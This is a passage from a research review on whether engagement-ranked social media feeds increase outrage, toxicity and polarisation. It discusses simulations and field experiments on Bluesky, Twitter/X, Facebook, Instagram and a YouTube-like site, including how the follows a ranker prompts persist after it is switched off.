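On the real network, how often the user had shared the author's posts before was by far the most informative input. People mostly share posts by those they agree with, so a ranker that favours authors they have shared before will mostly show them like-minded authors, producing homophily without data on anyone's opinion. The sentiment version has no information about the author, which probably explains why it didn't fragment opinions on the real network. It did show users 26% more negative content than the chronological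 feed.

The results for the popularity version are hard to interpret because only two of its three inputs measure popularity among all users. The third is the user's own history with the author. No version left out that history while keeping the other two, so popularity itself may have contributed little to the fragmentation. Chavalarias and colleagues suggest that regulators look at, and perhaps ban, some of the data that recommenders use, but removing public share counts would not help much if personal history caused most of the effect.

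The random network gives the rankers more room to change who is connected to whom. Chavalarias and colleagues explain that years of Twitter's own recommendations had already shaped the real network, and that its structure limited what could change in a month. The unchanged modularity there is therefore weak evidence that rankers are harmless. The random network starts with no relation between opinions and links, so it shows how rankers might help to sort a population that isn't yet sorted, though few real platforms have such a population.

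### Does maximising engagement "necessarily" polarise?

In the simulation, the sentiment version maximised predicted shares, yet on the real network it left opinions no more fragmented than the chronological feed did. A longer run might have ended differently, as the results on the random network suggest. But if fragmentation depends on the ranker's inputs, the initial network or the length of the run, maximising engagement isn't enough on its own to produce it.

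The word "necessarily" suits the result about negative posts better. On the random network, rankers increased exposure to negativity whenever users had any tendency to prefer negative posts, and the size of the increase hardly depended on the strength of that tendency. Even this result requires users to have the tendency.

Several assumptions also make the simulated ranker behave more like a similarity rule than a real one might. It predicts only shares, which become less likely as opinions differ more, and doesn't count angry replies to opponents, so it would put C last in the three-post example. Opinions also change only after a share, so B has a 22% chance of changing the user's opinion and C about 1%. A user who dislikes an opponent's post can't move further away in opinion unless she also shares it. Reading it can make her unfollow the author, however, so hostile exposure can easily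 divide the network but can hardly affect opinions directly.

The ranker also orders only posts from accounts the user already follows. Real feeds add posts by strangers, who might share the user's views or oppose them. The model therefore can't show whether those posts would increase or reduce fragmentation.

Finally, the simulation places opinions on a circle because this fitted the French parties best. A circle has no extremes, so the simulation can show people gathering in separate clusters but not becoming more radical. In Germano and colleagues' model, a different kind of counterexample, giving more weight to likes and shares reduces polarisation when moderates are as active as everyone else.

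## What do engagement-ranked feeds select, and how do people who post respond?

Engagement-ranked feeds contain more posts expressing outrage, anger and partisan hostility than chronological feeds. Some of these posts come from the reader's political opponents, which a similarity rule based on opinions would not predict. There is less evidence on how people who post respond. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts from users made their own posts less toxic. In another, an engagement-ranked feed had no significant effect on what people posted. Neither experiment tested whether people write differently because the ranking gives some posts a larger audience.

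### Popular posts on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build feeds for its users. They recruited 2,000 US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological and another ranked posts by engagement. The third, a "diversified extremity" feed, was also designed for engagement, but it ranked constructive political posts higher, and toxic political posts and posts by people who posted more than five times a day lower.

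Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content most. According to Northwestern University, the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

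What these results say about learned rankers depends on how the feed chose posts. The study's supplement describes three steps.

1. Collect the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky over the past 24 hours and the past seven days, leaving out spam, hate speech and pornography.
2. Convert the text of each post into an embedding, and pick the popular posts closest to those the user has liked before.
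3. Put the posts the user is most likely to engage with first, and favour the more recent of two posts with the same score.

The supplement also mentions a model that predicts engagement from data such as the user's likes and comments over the previous three days. But it doesn't describe training the model on participants' responses or retraining it during the experiment, and it gives a scoring formula only for the diversified feed. The engagement-ranked feed was therefore closer to the popularity ranking in Germano and colleagues' model than to the trained rankers on large platforms, though it also favoured text similar to what the user had liked.

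The increase in outrage mainly reflects the content of Bluesky's most popular posts. One referee of Brady and colleagues' plan thought that measuring the content of feeds the researchers had designed was almost a manipulation check, a test that the treatment works as intended. Another asked whether the engagement-ranked feed was meant to copy those of existing platforms.

Selection by popularity does seem to have been the main source of toxic posts. Posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, which the feed chose for their popularity across the platform, were more toxic in every week of the study. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. The posts from unfollowed accounts might have come from either political side. In an earlier, very small pilot, about 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts,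 a difference of three or four posts.

The diversified feed's formula favoured constructive posts, and the feed reduced toxicity and outrage, but it showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-ranked feed. Brady and colleagues offer two explanations. First, about a tenth of the constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which helped them rank higher in the engagement-ranked feed. Second, the diversified feed marked down prolific authors, who wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones. A feed's content can therefore differ from what its ranking weights suggest.

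More outrage in the feed didn't measurably change participants' views on issues such as abortion and gun control. Before the election, people with the engagement-ranked feed scored 0.5 points higher on a 100-point scale of extremity than those with the chronological feed (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 1.8). An effect of several points over eight weeks is therefore unlikely, but a smaller effect could still build up over years.

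### What Twitter's ranker selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied a learned ranker in actual use. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranker would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without seeing Twitter's ranking.

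The table gives the average difference between the two sets in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked posts compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
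| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The chronological posts came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger. The last row shows that participants wanted the political posts the ranker chose less than those in the chronological feed, which counts against the defence that the ranker merely gives people the politics they want.

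The changes in feeling are weaker evidence of polarisation. Participants read each post and immediately reported how it made them feel about the two sides, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions may not last. Reading about 20 posts and rating each one also differs a lot from scrolling through a feed.

### Allies or opponents?

A hostile post might be an ally's attack on the other side or an opponent's attack on the reader's side. Earlier research didn't settle which kind ranking algorithms promote more. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the political out-group drew more engagement, but their data were correlational and they could not tell what part the platforms' algorithms played.

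Milli and colleagues ran a better test. From the roughly 20 posts each participant had rated, they kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

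So Twitter's ranker showed people posts by opponents that they didn't want, along with allies' attacks that they were content to see. Ranking by what people say they want would have come closer to a similarity rule than ranking by engagement did. This doesn't show that the ranker gave opponents a larger share of the feed than the chronological feed did, because the comparison is with the posts people preferred. The pool of posts was also small, and the ranker had already selected about half of it. With more posts to choose from, participants might have picked some civil ones by opponents.

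When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile but did not show more posts from the reader's own side. A ranker can therefore control the amount of hostile content separately from the amount of agreeable content.

### Likes, reposts and replies

The most likely reason a ranker shows people posts they don't want is that people reply to posts they dislike, and platforms count replies as engagement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 715 US users of X in September and October 2024.

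They measured 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. For each participant, they correlated how important the person said each value was with how often it appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and with how much X's ranker favoured posts expressing it. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two measures put the values in the same order, and −1 that they put them in opposite orders.

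People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and those the ranker favoured was −0.15. The engagement data suggest a reason:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
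| Posts the ranker favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published code, which Epstein and colleagues cite, weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who likes posts she agrees with and occasionally replies to argue with others could therefore get a feed full of arguments.

Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 engagements from 149 people, so the 6.8% that were replies amount to only about 65. Their study is also observational, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

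The negative correlation might also have a simpler explanation. The amplification figures appear to describe X's ranker overall rather than for each user. The ranker amplified posts expressing tradition and security and demoted those expressing caring. If caring was among many participants' top values, the correlation would be negative even if the ranker had not learned what provokes each of them. Such a general tilt would fit the content audit of X by Gauthier and colleagues. Nature Asia reports that the audit found more conservative and activist posts in the ranked feed and fewer from traditional news outlets.

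People on the same political side can also hold different values. For example, a Democrat who cares little about tradition may see a post praising it from another Democrat. The study also covers only posts from followed accounts, so it leaves out recommended posts by strangers, where opponents may be more common. It therefore supports the claim that rankers select posts people disagree with in some respect, but it provides weaker evidence about political opponents than Milli and colleagues' study does.

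A statement by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports the explanation based on replies. After the study came out, Bier wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had recently multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but the change is evidence about the mechanism because X still rewarded replies and changed only whose posts benefited from them.

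The studies of Twitter and X suggest that a pure similarity rule captures only part of what an engagement ranker does. Likes and reposts push the ranker towards similar people, but replies can push it towards dissimilar ones. Engagement also differs from what people say they want. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) designed feeds around values they chose, the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds.

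### Hiding toxic posts

Ranking by predicted engagement would favour toxic posts only if they increase engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether they do with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and reduced the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

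People used the platforms less as a result. An index of time spent, reactions, posts, advertising views and similar measures fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and advertising views there fell by 27%. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. However, there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones, although profanity made no such difference. Curiosity can therefore lead people to click on posts they would rather avoid, and a ranker trained on clicks counts those clicks the same as clicks on posts people want to see.

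However, toxicity doesn't raise every form of engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that moving hostile political posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce liking or sharing. In Brady and colleagues' Bluesky study, the three groups logged in about equally often, but this is weak evidence because all participants were required to log in twice a day.

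The experiment also happened to test the feedback loop. If the platforms' rankers had learned from the treated users' new behaviour, they should have started to select different posts for them. But the posts they selected, including those the extension then hid, were as toxic on average as those selected for the control group. So the loop didn't operate at the level of the individual user in this experiment, at least for toxicity and over six weeks. The rankers may have relied mostly on other people's responses, or the change in engagement may have been too small for them to detect.

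### Does what people see change what they write?

Hiding toxic content also changed what participants wrote. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, compared with the average. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. If so, ranking toxic posts higher leads readers to write more of them, which adds to the supply of toxic posts available for ranking.

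Brady and colleagues' null result appears to contradict this. Their participants saw more toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly. In one set of analyses, they engaged less with toxic posts, by 1.6 percentage points.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The browser extension removed most toxic content, including comments and replies, so it also removed insults that people might have answered with their own. Brady and colleagues changed only the feed, where provocations are less personal. Their test was also less sensitive, because engagement with toxic posts was so rare that the standard statistical models failed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could use the average toxicity score of everything their participants wrote and compare it with a two-week baseline. One referee had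 warned that the effects of feeds in earlier studies were much smaller than the Bluesky experiment could reliably detect.

Participants' beliefs about what others find acceptable may also have held them back from posting toxic content. On Bluesky, those with the engagement-ranked feed thought that others found toxic posts less appropriate, by about five points on a 100-point scale, although seeing many such posts might be expected to suggest that others approve of them. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but the figures in the supplement indicate that they overestimated it. If people saw more toxicity and also expected more disapproval, the two effects on their own posts may have partly cancelled out.

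The contagion result is the more direct evidence because it measures the toxicity of what people wrote. But it shows that less exposure to toxic comments and posts reduces toxicity, which isn't quite the same as showing that an engagement-ranked feed increases it.

### When authors adapt to the ranking

People who post can also respond to the audience the ranking gives them. When they do, the ranker changes the supply of posts it later selects from. Most models in earlier sections leave out this further feedback loop, because their posts either come from a fixed set or simply express the author's current opinion.

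*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users, who influence each other through a fixed social network, and creators, whose opinions can also change. Each round of the model has three steps.

1. The recommender offers each user a few creators. In its "greedy" version, these are the creators closest to the user's own opinion.
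2. The user picks one of them. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her current opinion, the creator's, her contacts' and her own starting opinion.
3. The creator moves towards the users who picked them, while keeping some attachment to their own starting opinion.

A simplified example that leaves out social contacts and attachment to starting opinions shows the effect of adaptation. Four users have opinions of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and there is one creator on each side of neutral. Each user sees the nearer creator and gradually moves towards that creator's opinion. The table shows where the two sides end up.

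| Creators start at | If creators don't adapt | If creators adapt as fast as users |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.35 and 0.35 |
| −0.9 and 0.9 | −0.9 and 0.9 | −0.75 and 0.75 |

Creators who adapt become more like their audiences, so whether adaptation increases polarisation depends on where the creators started. Moderate creators move towards their more partisan audiences, which leaves the two sides further apart than if the creators had stayed put. Extreme creators become more moderate as they move towards their less extreme audiences.

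Schüepp and colleagues show that the greedy recommender makes creators form clusters. A recommender that also accounts for a user's wider social network produces fewer clusters, but the content matches each user somewhat less well. They build on a 2024 model by Lin and colleagues in which, they report, users and creators polarised even with standard methods for promoting diversity.

Their clustering measure compares each user's distance from her own group with her distance from the nearest other group. The distance between the two sides ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 across the four outcomes in the table, but all four would get the highest possible score because everyone on each side ends up with the same opinion. So more clustering in this model doesn't necessarily mean more extreme opinions.

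In the model, users also engage most with content close to their own opinion. The recommender is a similarity rule in this respect, so content creators can learn to agree with their audience but not to be angrier or to provoke the other side, even though evidence from Twitter and Bluesky suggests the ranking would reward both. In the three-post example from the previous section, the ally's hostile post gets about 40% more shares than the calm one. An author who noticed this could become more hostile without changing position.

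### What experiments on readers can't measure

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, that people who post learn from this what will spread, and that what everyone can see gradually changes as a result. Clementson concludes that ranking could therefore have serious effects on the platform as a whole even if its effects on individual readers are small or mixed.

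If people adapt their posts to the ranking, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also understate the ranking's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts are hostile before a platform introduces engagement ranking. People who post adapt, and a few years later 20% of posts are hostile. The chronological feed now contains 20% hostile posts and the ranked feed 30%. An experiment comparing the two would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although ranking has raised the hostile share of the ranked feed by 20 points. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, and add that ranking can also change the chronological feed by affecting whom people follow.

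Brady and colleagues' null result is not strong evidence against this argument. Their experiment changed what participants saw, but other Bluesky users kept their usual feeds, so participants' hostile posts were no more likely than before to reach a large audience. The result is evidence about whether people imitate what they read, but it can't show how they would respond if ranking gave their outraged posts a larger audience. The toxicity experiment has the same limitation, so its positive result doesn't confirm Clementson's argument either.

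The posts on a platform can also change because different people are posting. Bluesky grew rapidly during the study, and Brady and colleagues compared a sample of people who had joined before September 2024 with people who joined later. The newcomers' posts scored slightly higher for moral outrage (0.27 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1) but no higher for toxicity. A researcher who saw only that outrage was rising could easily have attributed the rise to ranking rather than to the change in who was posting. An experiment to isolate the effect of rewards would have to vary how widely the platform distributes different people's posts and then track what those people write next.

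## What happens when people are moved on to or off an engagement-ranked feed?

In large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, moving people off an engagement-ranked feed had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. In the experiment on X, moving people on to one made their views on policy and current events more conservative. It also led them to follow more conservative accounts, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. Neither move changed affective polarisation.

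### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta let outside academics run experiments on its platforms during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior…*, compared users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual ranked one. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and ran from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

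People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. They did not differ significantly from people with ranked feeds in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

Facebook's ranker seems to have favoured politically one-sided sources over mixed ones, whichever side they were on. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in the ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological one, while opposing sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. Like-minded posts therefore outnumbered opposing ones by about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds. A similarity rule based on opinions would have raised that ratio in the ranked feed.

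Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested similarity more directly. For half of 23,377 users, Facebook gave a lower rank for three months to posts from friends, Pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically mixed sources filled most of the gap.

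None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity, changed significantly. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Users became slightly more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, and slightly less likely to engage with each opposing post they saw. A ranker trained on those responses would tend to move like-minded posts back up in the feed.

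In another of the 2020 experiments, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but polarisation did not change. In Oliveira and colleagues' simulations, reposting alone could divide a population. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because everyone else still saw and spread reshared posts.

Starnini and colleagues acknowledge in their review of opinion models that the changes to Meta's feeds did not reduce polarisation as predicted. Several explanations are possible. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change in the feed may change little of the political information a person gets. Three months may also be too short for an effect to appear. Guess and colleagues pointed out that people with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends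 whose own feeds were ranked.

Nyhan and colleagues also suggest that reducing exposure to like-minded content might lower polarisation less than increasing exposure would raise it. They chose to reduce exposure rather than increase it for ethical reasons, so their experiment didn't test the effect of an increase.

### One-sided recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such an increase in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

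In three of these, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four suggestions, and so on for up to five videos. Two of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, and three did for others.

The one-sided suggestions lowered the share of liberal videos among those conservatives chose to watch by 12 percentage points, and raised it among liberals by 6 points. Opinions on the two issues hardly changed. Liu and colleagues found two significant effects, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates whose first video was conservative became 0.05 more conservative.

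The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that watching increasingly extreme videos radicalises people. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. But moderates' opinions depended on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect some persuasion.

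Sessions in the first three experiments averaged 23 minutes, and the suggestions depended on the current video, not on what each person had watched before. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a similarity rule doesn't polarise most people in one sitting, at least on these two issues, but they provide little evidence about a ranker that learns from its users for months.

### Switching the ranking on and off at X

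Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved some people on to a ranked feed and others off it. In July 2023, they recruited active US users of X, 76% of whom used the ranked "For you" feed and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

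The design is effectively two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed switched to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared each group that switched with the people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

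| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, people who switched the ranking on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

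Lack of data is unlikely to explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. That comparison included three times as many people, and its reported results imply that any liberal shift was probably no larger than about 0.03 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarisation are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. But Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation by reranking hostile posts, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also reports a significant effect on polarisation. The null result therefore seems to depend partly on which posts X's ranker selected.

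### What X's ranked feed promoted

To find out what the ranker selected, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. A language model then labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account it came from.

The ranked feed favoured posts that were already popular. They had an average of about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The makeup of the feed also changed:

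| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the ranker increased the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones, in both political groups. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts shown to Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of those shown to Republicans and Independents.

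Overall, X's ranker showed Democrats more conservative posts, which a similarity rule based on opinions can't explain. It did resemble such a rule in its treatment of activists, because it favoured those from the user's own side in both groups.

### Follows that outlast the feed

The experiment on X is the closest field test of coevolution among these studies because it measured people's links as well as their opinions. After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Participants moved on to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, and especially conservative activists, by 0.18. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Moving people off the ranked feed had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts they followed.

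These follows also changed what people would see without the ranker. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of participants who had started on that feed. For those who had since switched to the ranked feed, they used the chronological feed each person would have seen after switching back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher in these feeds than in the feeds of participants who had stayed on the chronological setting. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

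This increase is about three times the 2.9 points by which the ranked feed raised the share of conservative posts after adjusting for differences between users. The ranker's indirect effect, through follows, may therefore be larger than its direct effect on the feed. The comparison is rough because most of the users included in the 2.9-point estimate had used the ranked feed before the experiment, so the accounts they followed may already have reflected its suggestions.

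A few new follows can have a large effect because a chronological feed shows everything the followed accounts post. If a user's feed contains 100 posts a day and 15 are conservative, following two conservative activists who each post six times a day raises the conservative share from 15% to 24% (27 of 112). Once she follows them, their posts appear in her chronological feed without the ranker having to select them.

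The experiment therefore provides evidence for much of the loop in coevolutionary models. Recommendations changed people's opinions and links, and the new links changed what they would see later. The experiment doesn't show whether the new follows changed opinions or the new opinions led to the follows, and it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

### How an off-switch can look harmless

If people keep following the accounts a ranker led them to, switching it off doesn't fully undo the effect of switching it on. Suppose, using invented numbers chosen to be close to those from X, that the ranker directly adds three percentage points to the share of conservative posts and the follows it prompts add nine more. Switching it off would then remove only three of the twelve points.

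| Stage | Feed | Conservative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user tries the ranked feed | Chronological | 15% |
| First day with the ranked feed | Ranked | 18% |
| After several weeks of new follows | Ranked | 27% |
| After switching back | Chronological | 24% |

Suppose also that each extra percentage point makes opinions 0.01 standard deviations more conservative, and that opinions move back if the share falls. Switching the ranking on raises the share from 15% to 27% and moves opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off lowers the share only to 24% and moves opinions back by 0.03, which is too small for most experiments to detect. A researcher who tested only switching it off might conclude that the ranker was harmless, although it caused the whole 0.12 shift.

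Switching the ranking on generally measures its direct effect plus the effect of new follows, whereas switching it off measures only the direct effect. Coevolutionary models can show the same asymmetry. In the adaptive voter model, for example, lowering the rewiring rate doesn't reconnect the network once it has split into groups that agree internally.

Simulating a chronological feed on an existing network has the same limitation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed where users see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted. Engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across those accounts. But if a ranker helped create those retweet relationships, the simulation doesn't remove that part of the ranker's influence.

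Gauthier and colleagues argue that persistent follows may explain why switching to a chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment. Guess and colleagues' participants had also used a ranked feed before the experiment, and switching to a chronological one did not remove their friends, Pages or groups. The results from X therefore make the Meta experiment weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. They don't show that Facebook's ranker changed anyone's opinions, because nobody in the Meta experiment moved from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

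This explanation fits Nyhan and colleagues' null result less well. They showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources, including sources the users already followed, which partly counteracted the existing network. If like-minded posts were keeping people polarised, cutting them by about a third should have had some effect, unless opinions persist after the feed changes. Nyhan and colleagues also found no difference between long-standing and newer Facebook users, although new follows can build up within weeks, as they did on X.

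Gauthier and colleagues cite a deactivation experiment from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This fits their explanation, but people who leave a platform lose its news, comments, conversations and posts from accounts they follow, as well as the ranker. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of links that the ranker created.

### Other explanations for the asymmetry

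Participants had chosen their feed before the experiment, so the people moved on to the ranked feed differed from those moved off it. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues weighted the two groups to have similar characteristics. But they acknowledge that weighting can't remove differences they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

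The averages in all four groups fit the idea that the ranker has lasting effects:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched ranking on | Stayed on ranked feed | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

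The three groups that had recently used the ranked feed gave similar answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed was less conservative. One would expect this pattern if ranking has most of its effect within seven weeks and the effect then persists. The evidence is only suggestive, because people in the first two groups had chosen a different feed from people in the last two.

Persistence could also come from opinions themselves. Someone who has become sceptical about aid to Ukraine may stay sceptical even if the posts that persuaded her disappear. The ranker would then have a lasting effect without any change in the network. An experiment could separate the two explanations by switching the ranking on, then off, and removing the new follows for a random half of the participants.

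The evidence about which accounts people followed also comes from fairly few people. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 556 shared their account names. About 12% of those who switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who didn't, a difference of roughly ten people. Only 599 participants across all groups recorded their feeds at the end, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9.0-point increase in conservative posts is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

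Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, told PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional. The finding that switching the algorithm on matters more than switching it off would be more convincing if an earlier experiment had given reason to expect it.

The results come from one platform in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk bought it and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences and that platforms can change their rankers during a study without telling anyone. They also cite an audit that found Twitter's ranker favoured right-wing content before Musk's takeover, so the rightward tilt may not be entirely due to him.

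### One direction instead of two camps

On X, users who switched the ranking on moved in a conservative direction on average, whereas the hypothesis that engagement ranking polarises people predicts that both sides move apart. Republicans and Independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably.

Some opinion models produce a shift in one direction. In Baumann and colleagues' model, everyone moves to the same side if the issue is controversial and there is no homophily. But neither side has a built-in advantage, so chance and the initial opinions determine the direction. On X, the ranker showed both groups more conservative content, which is a simpler explanation for the direction of the shift there.

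A shift in one direction can still increase the spread of opinions. Suppose half the population is at −0.5 and half at +0.5, so the variance is 0.25. If only the second half moves, to +0.6, the variance rises to about 0.30. If everyone moves up by 0.1 instead, the variance stays the same. Gauthier and colleagues' main results are average shifts, which could come from either case. The pattern across parties suggests the first, as does their finding that the effect on views about the Trump investigations was concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

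Democrats' responses are also evidence about which update rule is right. The ranked feed showed them more conservative posts, which should have made them more conservative under assimilation and more liberal under distancing. It also showed them more posts by liberal activists, which should have made them more liberal under directional updating. None of these shifts was detectable. Bounded confidence could explain why conservative posts had no detectable effect on Democrats, since most of those posts were probably too far from their own opinions to influence them. But it doesn't explain why liberal activists moved Democrats less than conservative activists seem to have moved Republicans and Independents.

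## Does changing the ranking lower polarisation?

Changing which posts a feed favours can lower affective polarisation, but only slightly in the experiments so far. In the two main ones, feelings about the parties shifted by 1.5 to 2.5 degrees on 100-point scales. Both experiments altered feeds that platforms had already ranked, so they are better evidence of the effects of particular posts than of ranking by engagement.

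### Moving hostile posts down and adding more

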